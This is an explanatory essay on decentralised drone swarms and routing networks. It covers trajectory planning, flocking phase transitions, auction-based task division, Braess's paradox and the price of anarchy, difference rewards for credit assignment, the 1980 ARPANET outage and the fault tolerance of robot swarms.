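In 2022 Xin Zhou and others at Zhejiang University described in *Science Robotics* how ten palm-sized drones flew through a bamboo forest without satellite navigation or a pre-programmed map of the branches. Satellite navigation is often too unreliable under trees, and nobody can program the position of every branch in advance. ScienceAlert reports that each drone carried a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view, along with altitude sensors and a computer. According to Freethink's *Watch a drone swarm navigate a bamboo forest*, each also had an ultra-wideband radio sensor to correct its estimated position, and its computer could plan a flight path within milliseconds.

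The drones flew between the bamboo stems, crossed paths in dense traffic and followed a person. They sensed obstacles, estimated their positions and planned their paths without satellites or other outside infrastructure. Enrica Soria, a roboticist in Lausanne who took no part in the work, called it the first successful swarm flight outdoors in an unstructured environment. The two press accounts support her claim that this was new, but they provide little evidence of reliability because neither reports the drones' speeds, how far apart they flew or the number of failed attempts.

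An earlier system by some of the same engineers shows how such planning can work. In *Decentralized Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning for Multicopter Swarms* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), each drone planned a path several seconds long and broadcast it to the others, which treated it as a moving obstacle and planned around it. Each drone replanned whenever it needed to, without waiting for a shared signal. The drones were connected only by the broadcast network, which also synchronised their clocks.

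A planned path consists of short curves joined at waypoints, and the computer can change both the waypoints $\mathbf q$ and the time $\mathbf T$ allowed for each curve. It looks for the combination that minimises a weighted sum of costs,

$$\min_{\mathbf q,\,\mathbf T}\ \sum_x \lambda_x J_x.$$

The terms $J_x$ penalize control effort, flight time, impossible speeds or accelerations, closeness to obstacles, closeness to other drones, and uneven spacing of the points at which the computer checks the path. The weights $\lambda_x$ set how much each term matters. To check for collisions, the computer compares where two drones will be at the same moment, so their paths may cross if the drones reach the crossing at different times. It also requires more space between drones vertically than horizontally, because the air pushed down by one drone's rotors can destabilize another drone below it.

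Changing the timing helps most at a narrow gap. A planner that can change only the shape of a path sends one drone on a detour while another goes through. If the planner can also adjust timing, the second drone can slow down instead. In a simulated space with eight drones and 100 obstacles, Zhou and colleagues' planner took 16.9 seconds per flight, against 19.6 for an earlier planner that used fixed timing. But its drones flew closer together. The centres of the closest two came within about 0.61 metres of each other, against 0.79 with the earlier planner. Each drone had a radius of 0.25 metres, so neither planner caused a collision.

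The test in empty space also included planners that work out the whole group's paths before take-off. One produced safe paths, but its flights took 15.4 seconds, twice as long as the local planner's. Another was slightly quicker in the air at one setting but let drones overlap. These results count against those two planners but not against central planning in general. The local planner needed less than a millisecond per calculation, but it ran on a fast desktop processor and had to repeat the calculation during the flight.

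Without satellite positioning, each drone's estimate of its own position slowly drifts. Zhou and colleagues' drones corrected this drift by observing each other. If a drone detected a neighbour half a metre to the left of the neighbour's reported position, it could use the difference to make the two drones' position estimates consistent again. Each drone also removed its neighbours from its depth images so that it wouldn't map a passing drone as a fixed obstacle.

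In real indoor tests, three of these drones flew in turn through a course whose narrowest gap was less than a metre wide. The planner penalises paths that come too close but doesn't rule them out, and Zhou and colleagues note that the resulting path needs a further check. If a broadcast fails, a neighbouring drone may plan around a path that the sender has already abandoned, so more computing power can't always make up for a lost message.

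### Phases of collective motion

A small change in a swarm's rules can sharply change its behaviour. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of this effect using ten quadcopters near Bordeaux. The drones followed rules drawn from experiments on schooling fish. Each drone responded only to the positions and headings of the two others with the greatest calculated influence on its motion.

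The experimenters varied two gains. The attraction gain controlled how strongly a drone turned towards its neighbours, or away from them if they were too close. The alignment gain controlled how strongly it turned to fly in the same direction. To measure the result, they used polarisation,

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf e_i\right\|,$$

where $N$ is the number of drones and $\mathbf e_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in drone $i$'s direction of flight. If all ten fly the same way, $P$ is 1. If they fly in random directions, it is about 0.28 on average.

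At low alignment, the drones stayed in a loose group but flew in different directions. At high alignment, they flew together in the same direction. Verdoucq and colleagues call these phases "swarming" and "schooling", but "loose" and "aligned" are clearer names here because the ten drones are a swarm in both. Polarisation fluctuates most in a critical region between the two phases. In simulation, with the attraction gain at 0.5, this region covered alignment gains of 0.05 to 0.075. In the outdoor flights, it lay between 0.1 and 0.2, perhaps because the simulator simplified how drones move.

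The number of drones also matters. A simulated group of 20 drones needed about twice the alignment gain of a group of ten to reach the same polarisation. A group of 20 near the transition could therefore become firmly aligned after losing half its members, even if the other ten worked perfectly. Claims that swarms are robust often conflate surviving a loss with behaving as before.

The real drones also took longer to change phase when the alignment gain fell than when it rose. They lined up within about 5 seconds of a sudden rise, but took about 15 to become loose again after a fall. A strong gain turns the drones into line, but nothing forces them out of line when it falls, so small disturbances have to build up first.

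For the intruder tests, an eleventh drone flew toward the centre of the group. In one flight near the transition, it approached from the front and the whole group turned sharply. Polarisation dropped briefly, but the drones were aligned again within 5 or 6 seconds. In every phase, the group tended to split vertically to let the intruder through, then closed up about 5 seconds after it left.

In simulations with 200 runs per setting, a loose group mostly spread out, while an aligned group stayed compact and changed its velocity. A group near the transition between these phases spread out about as much as a loose group and changed its velocity about 1.5 times as much. It also recovered faster than an aligned group. The outdoor tests produced less data, with each scenario flown at least twice, and the results don't fit one simple pattern. In another example flight near the transition, the intruder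 raised polarisation instead of lowering it.

These flights were less distributed than "autonomous" in the study's title suggests. Each drone had its own control program, but the programs did not run on the drones. The programs received the drones' positions from a drone-show company's ground station once a second and sent back target positions through it twice a second. A reference station on the ground corrected the drones' satellite-based positions to within about 10 centimetres. The experiment is good evidence about local rules, but it cannot show that a swarm survives the loss of a central component, because all ten drones depended on one. It also didn't test whether a drone could detect an intruder with its own sensors.

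### Why a responsive group is easy to disturb

A drone that detects an intruder can alert the whole group by turning, if its neighbours copy the turn and their neighbours copy them. But copying also spreads turns caused by a gust or a false position reading.

A small model shows the effect. Let $m_t$ be how far the group's average heading has moved from its usual course at step $t$. At each step, the drones reproduce a fraction $g$ of that change through copying, and some outside influence adds a push $h$:

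$$m_{t+1} = g\,m_t + h.$$

If the push continues and $g$ is below 1, the heading settles at $h/(1-g)$. A push of 1 degree per step moves the group by 2 degrees when $g = 0.5$, and by 10 degrees when $g = 0.9$. The formula doesn't depend on where the push comes from, so a group set to avoid intruders quickly will also follow errors quickly. The formula stops applying when $g$ passes 1. In more complete models, the group then settles on a common direction and again resists small pushes.

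The size of $h$ depends on the source. Unrelated position errors in ten drones partly cancel, but the effects of a gust that hits all ten, or of a fault in a shared positioning system, do not. The model is also too simple to describe recovery. It predicts that a group close to the transition will return to its course slowly, whereas Verdoucq and colleagues' simulated drones recovered faster there than in the aligned phase.

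Their simulations did show a drawback near the transition, where the intruder greatly reduced the smallest distance between drones. In the aligned phase, that distance grew by about a metre. Verdoucq and colleagues acknowledge that greater sensitivity also makes the swarm more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings.

A drone could wait for a second neighbour to turn, or for the signal to last a full second, before reacting. This would filter out many errors, but a drone flying at 8 metres per second would travel 8 metres during that second. The swarm could also change its gains during the flight, using strong alignment for travelling and weaker alignment for searching or avoiding threats. The group would need 15 seconds to loosen, which is too slow to work well against a sudden threat, so the swarm would have to switch beforehand.

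### Dividing work by auction

Flocking keeps drones together, but a search usually goes faster if they separate. One common way to divide the work is an auction. Each drone bids its estimate of what a task would require, such as flight time or energy, and the lowest bid wins. The drones don't need to share their maps, battery levels or plans, because each one takes its own into account when it calculates its bid.

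Suppose drones A, B and C have to search three areas, and each can take only one. Their flight times in minutes are:

| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The drones bid on the areas one at a time, from north to south. A wins the north with a bid of 2 minutes, B wins the centre with 3, and C wins the south with 4. The total of 9 minutes is the lowest possible here. Auctioning areas one at a time doesn't always find the best division, because an early winner may have been the only drone close to a later area.

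Now suppose A's bid for the north gets lost. If one drone acts as auctioneer and announces the winners, B wins the north with a bid of 4 minutes. A then wins the centre, also with 4, and C still takes the south. The total rises to 12 minutes, but every area still gets a drone, and the last one still arrives after 4 minutes.

The result is worse if there is no auctioneer and each drone works out the winners from the bids it receives. If only B misses A's bid, A and B each record themselves as the winner of the north. B doesn't bid for the centre, so C wins it with a bid of 5. Each drone has assigned itself an area, but A and B both fly north and no drone searches the south.

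The drones can repair this by repeatedly exchanging lists of the best bids they know. When B learns that A bid 2 for the north, it gives up that area and bids 3 for the centre, which beats C's 5. C then takes the south, which restores the original plan. The repair works only if a later message gets through. A drone that misses 40% of messages at random would miss five repeats in a row about 1% of the time, but real outages tend to last, so five quick repeats may all fail.

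Distance makes it harder for drones to divide up work. In a flock, the most important messages come from the nearest drones, and Vásárhelyi and colleagues found that these messages were also the easiest to receive. Drones that divide up a search fly away from each other, so a message about a change of plan may have to cross the longest and least reliable links.

A drone that wins an area can also crash before it finishes searching, so each claim can be set to expire unless the drone renews it. The other drones then auction the area again. If the first drone has only had a radio fault, two drones will search the same area. When a person's life is at stake, designers may reasonably accept some duplicate searching to avoid leaving part of the area unsearched.

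### Rules, planners and learned policies

Hand-written rules need little information and computing power, and engineers can see which term made a drone turn. In 2025 flights, Verdoucq and colleagues produced several useful kinds of motion using two gains and two neighbours per drone. They point out that such simple rules limit the swarm's ability to pursue complex goals, and suggest adding a higher-level system to make decisions about those goals.

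On-board planning suits cluttered places better, because a drone can consider the next few seconds before choosing a path. But the drone needs a map of nearby obstacles, a good estimate of its own position and its neighbours' plans. It also has limited computing power, because a small drone can't carry a large processor. Zhou and colleagues' planner takes longer to run as the number of relevant neighbours grows, although it can ignore those whose paths are too far away. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed the Primitive-Swarm planner to need very little computing and to work for larger groups.

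In a learned policy, a neural network turns camera images, distances or messages directly into flight commands. Designers can train the network centrally and run it separately on each drone, as with routers. It can use patterns that are hard to describe in a rule, and once trained it may need less computing than a planner that searches for a new path each time. But it is harder to explain why it made a particular turn, and what it learns depends on the reward and the simulator used in training.

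Vásárhyelyi and colleagues wrote the rules for their drones themselves and let a computer choose only 11 numerical settings. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates, tried 15,000 sets of settings. It tested each set in a 10-minute simulation of 100 drones and scored it on collisions, speed, alignment and staying connected. The search took two to six days on a supercomputer. It found, to the designers' surprise, that a gentle push that began far away worked better than a hard push at close range.

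When the team repeated the simulation 100 times at each speed, the best settings still caused occasional collisions, which they defined as two drones coming within 3 metres of each other. The score had to fall gradually with each collision to guide the algorithm towards better settings, and a denser flock scored well on alignment and connection. The team therefore increased the repulsion by hand before flying real drones.

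Rewards in reinforcement learning can create the same problem. If a shortcut earns 10 points but has a 5% chance of causing a collision with a 100-point penalty, its expected value is still 5 points, so training will favour it. A larger penalty reduces the risk but can produce a drone that hardly moves. Neither penalty guarantees that drones will avoid each other, so they need a separate safety check.

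Simulator errors can be just as serious. An alignment gain of 0.06 put Verdoucq and colleagues' simulated drones in the critical region, but the same gain outdoors would have left the real group loose. Their engineers could correct this by raising the gain. With a neural network, the same mismatch might be spread over thousands of weights, and the usual remedy would be to improve the simulator and retrain.

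For open airspace with good positioning, hand-written rules have the strongest evidence, including flights with 30 drones. Planning is better supported among trees and in narrow gaps. Learned policies are most attractive where neither a rule nor a map captures what the drone needs to know. They can also handle just one part of the job, such as recognising neighbours in a camera image, while a planner chooses the path.

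## When do good local decisions make the whole worse?

Every policy is meant to do well by some measure. A router might minimise the delay of its own packets, and a drone might maximise the area it photographs. Even when every unit does well by its own measure, the swarm can do badly because each unit's actions change the conditions for the others.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which a new road makes every journey longer. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives a small version in which one unit of traffic, made up of a huge number of tiny packets, goes from S to T through either V or W. In the table, $x$ is the share of the traffic on a given link.

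| Link | Delay |
|---|---|
| S to V | $x$ |
| V to T | 1 |
| S to W | 1 |
| W to T | $x$ |

Half the packets take each route, so every packet has a delay of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Switching routes would not shorten any packet's delay, and a central planner could not lower the average.

Now the operator adds a link from V to W with no delay. The first packet to use it goes from S through V and W to T in 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, so others follow. The link from S to V never takes longer than 1, even with all the traffic on it, so it is never slower than the link from S to W. For the same reason, going from V through W to T is never slower than going straight from V to T. All the packets end up on the new route, so both variable links carry all the traffic and the delay is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A single packet that switched back to an old route would still take 2. If no packets used the new link, the delay would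 return to 1.5.

Braess's paradox occurs here even though every packet is routed using exact, current delays, whereas the ARPANET's oscillations depended on outdated delay reports. The paradox also doesn't require selfish users. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that a shortest-path protocol leads to the same result if it uses delay as its metric.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a network loses when nobody coordinates the routes. It compares the total delay $C$ at equilibrium, where no packet can shorten its trip by changing route alone, with the lowest total delay that any plan could achieve:

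$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{C(\text{equilibrium})}{C(\text{optimum})}.$$

In Braess's network with the extra link, the average delay is 2 when all traffic takes its own fastest route, and the lowest possible average is 1.5, so the ratio between them is 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that this ratio is at most 4/3 in a network of any size if every link's delay has the linear form $ax+b$, where $x$ is the traffic on the link and $a$ and $b$ are not negative.

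Their proof starts from an equilibrium with total delay $C$ and halves the traffic on every link. A link with load $x$ contributes $ax^2+bx$ to the total, so a little extra traffic adds $2ax+b$ per unit. At half the load, this marginal delay is $ax+b$, which is the link's delay at full load. At equilibrium, packets with the same start and destination all have the same delay, and no unused route is quicker. The halved traffic therefore has equal marginal delays on all its routes, which is the condition for the lowest possible total for that amount of traffic. That total is at least $C/4$, because halving the load cuts $ax^2$ to a quarter and $bx$ to a half. Putting the other half of the traffic back adds at least $C/2$, however a planner arranges it. So no plan can bring the total below $\tfrac{3}{4}C$.

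The bound assumes that each user controls a negligible share of the traffic and knows the delays exactly, that the amount of traffic is fixed, and that the routes have settled. Most importantly, it assumes that delays are linear. If one of two parallel links has a constant delay of 1 and the other has a delay of $x^{10}$, where $x$ is its share of the traffic, users choosing for themselves all take the second link and have a delay of 1. A planner would move about 21% of the traffic to the constant link, which cuts the average delay to about 0.28, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. It grows without limit as delays get steeper. This matters for routers because the delay in a queue rises very steeply near capacity.

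Roughgarden and Tardos give a weaker guarantee for any continuous delays that never fall as traffic grows. The total delay at equilibrium is no higher than the total under an optimal plan carrying twice as much traffic. Even this guarantee can fail if there are only a few users and each must send all its traffic along one path.

Adding a single link to a network can multiply the total delay by at most 4/3 when delays are linear, and by at most 2 otherwise, according to *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (2026).

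These are worst cases, and ordinary networks often do much better. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports a price of anarchy of exactly 1 for road traffic in Sioux Falls, up to about 37,000 trips per hour. It rises above 1 at medium loads and falls back towards 1 in very heavy traffic. But the paper also constructs a three-link network that is inefficient at every load. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2004), in *On Selfish Routing in Internet-Like Environments*, simulated users choosing their own routes over realistic networks. The average delay was close to optimal, but some links became much more congested.

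### Three causes of bad collective results

Units may have different owners with different aims. Qiu and colleagues studied overlays, groups of computers that relay each other's traffic to avoid slow default routes. Overlay users want low delay, while the network's operator wants to keep links from overloading. When the operator changes the default routes, the users pick new relays, and the traffic no longer matches the operator's plan. Drones from two delivery companies could have a similar conflict over a narrow corridor between tall buildings. If one company sent its drones the long way round, its deliveries would take longer, and its competitor would have the corridor to itself.

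Units can also share an aim but lack the information to pursue it. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives an example with two routers that each have one packet to send. A shared link costs $x^3$ in total for $x$ packets, and each router also has a private link that costs 2 per packet. If neither router knows about the other's packet, both choose the shared link, expecting a cost of 1. The total cost is then 8, but it would have been 4 if both had used their private links and 3 if only one had. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) describes a drone search in which the whole swarm earns one reward for newly observed ground. No drone can calculate that reward from its own observations. If messages don't arrive, two drones may search the same ground even though neither benefits.

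The third cause is a local reward that doesn't match the global objective. Suppose one company owns all the routers in Braess's network and rewards each router for keeping the delay of its own packets low. The reward leaves out the delay those packets cause to others, so the routers fill the new link. A drone that earns a point for every hectare it photographs has the same problem, because it earns just as much for photographing a field another drone has already covered.

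The remedy depends on the cause. Better messages would help the two routers with the shared link, but not Braess's network, where the delay information is already accurate. A company can change the rewards of its own drones, but not of a competitor's.

### Credit assignment

When a swarm does well or badly, the designer has to work out how much each unit contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem. It matters most in training, because a unit that gets credit for useless actions will learn to repeat them.

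A designer can give each unit a purely local reward for its own work or give every unit the same shared reward, the global objective $G$. Another option is the difference reward, which compares the result with what it would have been without that unit:

$$D_i = G(\text{all units}) - G(\text{all units except } i).$$

Suppose three drones search two areas, and $G$ is the number of different areas searched. Drone A searches the north, B searches the south, and C searches the south again, so $G$ is 2.

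| Drone | Area | Local reward | Shared reward | $G$ without this drone | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | South | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | South | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Under the local reward, C receives full credit for repeating B's work. Under the shared reward, C receives as much as A does. Under the difference reward, C gets nothing, but neither does B, because C would have covered the south without B.

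Now suppose there is a third area in the east. If C moves there, $G$ rises to 3. C's local reward stays at 1, which gives it no incentive to move. Its shared reward rises from 2 to 3 and its difference reward from 0 to 1, so both encourage the move. But if A's camera fails at the same moment, $G$ stays at 2. The shared reward then doesn't reflect the benefit of C's move, while the difference reward still rises to 1.

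When unit $i$ changes its action, its difference reward $D_i$ and $G$ change by the same amount, because the term subtracted from $G$ doesn't depend on what the unit does. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward "factored" if it always moves in the same direction as $G$ when the unit changes its action, and they warn that local rewards can add up to the global total without being factored. In Braess's network, the packets' delays add up to the total delay, yet each packet's best choice makes the total worse. In the table, the difference rewards are the better guide even though they add up to only 1 while $G$ is 2.

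A shared reward is factored too, but it becomes harder to learn from as the swarm grows. With 100 drones, most of the variation in each drone's reward comes from the other 99. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that simulated drones learned better from individual rewards than from a shared one at all five task densities tested. An individual reward is safe only if duplicated or harmful work doesn't increase it, and the difference reward is a general way to ensure that. *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train drones to search for and follow intruding drones.

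Even with good rewards, agents that change their behavior at the same time can still fail to coordinate. If B and C both respond to their zero rewards by flying east, they duplicate each other's search there and nobody searches the south.

### Wolpert and Tumer's routing experiments

In the early 2000s, Wolpert and Tumer tested a form of difference reward on several simulated networks of 5 to 18 routers. Each router kept a record of past loads and the rewards that followed. To choose a link, it found the most similar past case for each option and took the option with the best reward. Wolpert and Tumer compared this method with an idealised shortest-path method that used the recent load on every router, which is more information than real routers have.

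The results below are for a version of Braess's network. They give the average cost per packet, before and after the extra link.

| Traffic load | Shortest paths, before | Shortest paths, after | Difference reward, before | Difference reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

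The new link helped both methods in light traffic, so removing it would have been a mistake. At a load of 4, the link raised the cost of shortest-path routing by 21%, but the cost of difference-reward routing by less than 2%. Tao and colleagues' policy-gradient routers also learned to avoid such a link using only a shared reward, but their network had very few choices to learn.

On another small network, the extra link made shortest paths worse in seven of eight tests and the difference-reward routers worse in two. The largest gap was 8.35 against 5.93, which is 41%. (The paper's text gives slightly different totals, and a largest gap of 32%, but these don't match its tables.)

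In these tests, however, a program with full knowledge of the network's loads made half of the routing decisions in place of the simple learner. Without that program, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the Braess network and worse than it on the largest network, where more routers had a choice of links. The reward was also approximate, because its calculation removed all the traffic for a router's destination, not just the packets that router had handled. So the experiments support the choice of reward more strongly than they support the learning method.

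The reward also ignored the effect of current packets on later queues. Wolpert and Tumer show that this can matter even with one router and two links. Suppose the cost per packet is $x^2$ on one link and $1-x$ on the other, where $x$ is the share of recent packets on the first link. Choosing the lower-cost link for each new packet keeps $x$ near 0.618, with an average cost of about 0.38. Keeping $x$ near 0.55 lowers the average to about 0.37, because each packet then does less harm to later ones.

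### The missing case

The difference reward depends on $G(\text{all units except } i)$, which can't be measured directly because unit $i$ was present. A designer can calculate it with a formula if one exists, rerun a simulator without the unit, or train a program to estimate it. A formula needs a good model of the task, and extra runs take time. Outdoors, a designer can't repeat a flight without one drone in exactly the same wind.

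Comparing results with and without a unit can also misjudge its contribution. If a task takes three drones and only one has arrived, removing that drone changes nothing, so it earns no credit for a useful first step. One proposed remedy, D++, adds imaginary copies of the drone to see what would happen if others joined it.

In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) tested the value of measuring each unit's contribution exactly. Eight units (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a simulated fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with the same random events but without one unit's firefighting. The extra burning in that step is the unit's difference reward. A unit that duplicates a teammate's treatment of the same cells receives zero reward.

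Moghaddasi trained eight sets of policies with each kind of reward and tested them on 30 new fires. The score is how long the cells burned, averaged over the map, so lower is better.

| Feedback during training | Burn score |
|---|---|
| One reward shared by all | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells on or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a trained critic | 27.0% |

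The difference reward beat each of the others in all eight matched pairs of runs. The critic's failure is more surprising, because it predicted the team's results well, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. But the credit it gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large, and it ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A critic can predict how a fire will develop mostly from the state of the fire, without learning how much one crew contributes.

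A training fault may explain some of the poor score, since half of the policies trained on the critic's credit had stopped changing. When Moghaddasi removed the setting responsible, the score was still no better than with the shared reward. Estimated credit can help in other systems. In Chen and colleagues' traffic-splitting routers, credit estimated by a similar comparison brought the busiest link much closer to its optimum. The wildfire result comes from a single-author preprint about one simulated task, and its replay covers only one step, so it gives no credit for a firebreak that stops the fire ten steps later. It is still good evidence that designers should check a critic's credit directly, as well as its predictions.

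### From aligned units to a misaligned swarm

Braess's paradox supports a more general argument about safety:

1. Each unit is aligned with its own objective, meaning that it takes the best action by that objective, given what the other units do.
2. A unit's action also affects the results of other units.
3. The unit's objective leaves out some of those effects.
4. The units can therefore settle in a state that none of them can improve on alone, although a different set of actions would serve the global objective better.
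5. So showing that every unit is aligned doesn't show that the swarm is.

The second premise holds wherever units share a queue, a radio channel or airspace. Braess's network proves that the fourth step is possible, since its packets settle at a delay of 2 when 1.5 is achievable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that safety analysis usually pairs one risk with one type of agent. An analyst using that approach could examine every router in Braess's network individually and find nothing wrong.

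The third premise is the easiest to change, because a designer can choose the objectives. Roughgarden and Tardos explain that, under mild conditions, the best set of routes is an equilibrium if each packet minimizes marginal cost instead of delay. For a link with delay $x$, the marginal cost is $2x$, which is the packet's own delay plus the delay it adds for the others. With half the traffic on each old route in Braess's network, an old route has a marginal cost of 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, and the new one has a marginal cost of 2 × 0.5 + 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. No packet gains by switching, and the real delay stays at 1.5. For a unit that carries a very small share of the traffic, minimizing marginal cost is equivalent to maximizing the difference reward.

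Inside one company's routers, the extra charge is only a number in a calculation. If users have to bear it, for example as added delay, it removes less of the loss. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that adding such charges to two parallel links with linear delays can cut the worst ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19, counting the charges themselves, and that no such scheme can do better.

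A central plan can also close the gap by assigning routes directly, sometimes for only part of the traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos cite a result for parallel links in which a manager who controls a fixed fraction of the traffic can keep the total delay within a fixed multiple of the optimum. Choosing which harmful links to close is hard because, in the worst case, no fast method can guarantee a better choice than leaving every link open, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions.

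These remedies work where one owner sets all the objectives and can measure the side effects. They don't help where owners disagree about the global objective, as competing networks on the Internet do. Giving every unit the global objective doesn't guarantee the best result either. The two controllers in Witsenhausen's problem have the same objective and can still get stuck with poor decision rules.

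## How far can one faulty or hostile unit's effects spread?

Units in a swarm act on each other's messages, so a fault in one can reach units it never contacts directly. On 27 October 1980, two routers with faulty hardware made almost the whole ARPANET unusable for several hours. Rosen, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, which ran the network, traced the failure to three copies of a single routing update.

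### The ARPANET failure of 1980

The ARPANET's routers flooded their updates through the network, so a router often received several updates from the same source and had to work out which was newest. Every update carried a sequence number from 0 to 63. After 63 the count began again at 0, so the larger of two numbers wasn't always the newer. A router treated update $n$ as newer than update $m$ if either

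$$n > m \ \text{ and } \ n - m \le 32, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n < m \ \text{ and } \ m - n > 32.$$

Under this rule, an update numbered 5 counts as newer than one numbered 60, because a gap of 55 suggests that the count has passed 63 and started again. A router stored the number of each newer update and sent the update to all its neighbours, and it discarded older updates.

During the failure, updates from router 50 filled the other routers' memories. They carried only three numbers, 8, 40 and 44.

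| Pair | Difference | Newer update |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 40 | 32 | 40 |
| 40 and 44 | 4 | 44 |
| 44 and 8 | 36 | 8 |

A router holding number 8 accepted 40 and passed it on, then did the same with 44, and then with 8 again. This cycle took up most of the routers' computing time and memory. Neighbouring routers tested the link between them by exchanging short greetings. A router with no free memory couldn't receive them, so the routers declared working links dead.

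The three numbers should never have been in the network together. A router could create at most a dozen updates a minute, so it needed two or three minutes to get from 8 to 40, and by then number 8 should have been long gone. Rosen found the explanation by writing the numbers in binary:

| Number | Binary |
|---|---|
| 44 | 101100 |
| 40 | 101000 |
| 8 | 001000 |

The three updates were identical except for their numbers, 44, 40 and 8. Losing one bit turns 44 into 40, and losing another turns 40 into 8. Router 50 and its neighbour, router 29, both had hardware faults, and Rosen concluded that one of them had probably sent update 44 and then resent it with bits missing. A checksum, a number calculated from a packet's contents, would have exposed a bit lost between routers. But a router that resent an update rebuilt it from a table in memory, and the software didn't check that table every time.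 The hardware could also detect lost bits, but the engineers had switched that feature off because it raised too many false alarms, each of which halted the machine.

The engineers restarted several routers in their own building. Each worked well until they reconnected it, when its neighbours sent it the three updates and it failed again. Restarting every router at the same moment would have ended the problem, since no router would have had a copy to pass on, but the engineers could not do that remotely.

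Within an hour, the network's operators had a software patch that made every router ignore updates from router 50. Sending a patch to the whole network normally took a few minutes. This time it took hours, because they could reach most routers only through the network that had failed.

To prevent a repeat, the engineers changed "$\le 32$" to "$< 32$" in the rule. Update 40 then no longer counts as newer than update 8, so a router holding 8 keeps it, which breaks the cycle. Rosen warned that related problems could still occur. He wanted each router to detect when any high-priority process was using too much of its computing time, then put itself into a state in which engineers could restart it remotely.

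The ARPANET could run without router 50, which was off the network throughout the outage. The updates that router 50 had left behind caused the damage, because healthy routers kept forwarding them as their rule required. The limit of a dozen new updates a minute gave no protection because no router was creating new ones.

### When extra units help

The usual argument that swarms are robust concerns a simpler failure, in which a unit stops working and others take over. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argue in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* that swarms have no single point of failure and that they tolerate faults without special effort from the designer.

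Some arithmetic shows when this is true. Suppose that a swarm of $n$ units needs at least $k$ of them, that each works with probability $r$, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The probability that the swarm can do its job is

$$R = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, r^i (1-r)^{n-i}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $i$ units work. If ten drones each have a 90% chance of finishing a mission and the mission needs seven of them, $R$ is 98.7%. If it needs all ten, leaving no spares, $R$ is only 35%.

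If all the drones run the same software, and a bug stops every one of them on 1% of missions, the swarm's reliability falls from $R$ to $0.99R$.

| Drones | Needed | Mission fails, independent faults only | Mission fails, with the shared bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 14 | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 70 | Less than 1 in 100 million | 1.0% |

Going from 10 drones to 100 makes failure more than a million times less likely without the bug, but with the bug it cuts the failure rate by only a little more than half, and adding more drones can't bring the rate below 1%.

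Winfield and colleagues studied 30 simulated robots that gather round an object to contain it. Their list of possible faults included only those in individual robots, because the swarm had no shared components, and they treated design errors separately. But identical robots have the same design errors, so one error can affect them all. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving some units different software or sensors, although this costs more and the different versions still have to work together.

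### Partly failed robots

A swarm can also fail because a broken unit hinders the working ones, which the formula doesn't account for. Winfield and colleagues checked how six faults affected five behaviours of their swarm. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. A robot that lost all power did little harm because the others steered round it. The worst case was a robot whose motors had failed but whose radio still worked. Its neighbours continued to treat it as a member of the group and stayed close to it, which held the swarm back.

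They then estimated reliability on the assumption that a single anchored robot stops the swarm. If $p_1$ is the chance that a robot's motors alone fail and $p_6$ is the chance that it fails completely, a swarm of $N$ robots works with probability

$$R = (1-p_1)^N - p_6^N.$$

With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_6 = 0.1$, three robots give 99.6% and 100 robots give 90.5%. The best size is between three and four robots, which is too few to produce the swarm's intended behaviour. But the assumption is pessimistic, and later experiments with real robots showed that a swarm can often break free.

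Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested ten small wheeled robots that move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot can sense whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not the beacon's direction. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moves the group towards the beacon. This method needs at least five robots.

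The experimenters disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each case.

| Fault | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to move past a robot that has no effect) | 328 s |
| One robot dead | 387 s |
| Two robots dead | 453 s |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 s |

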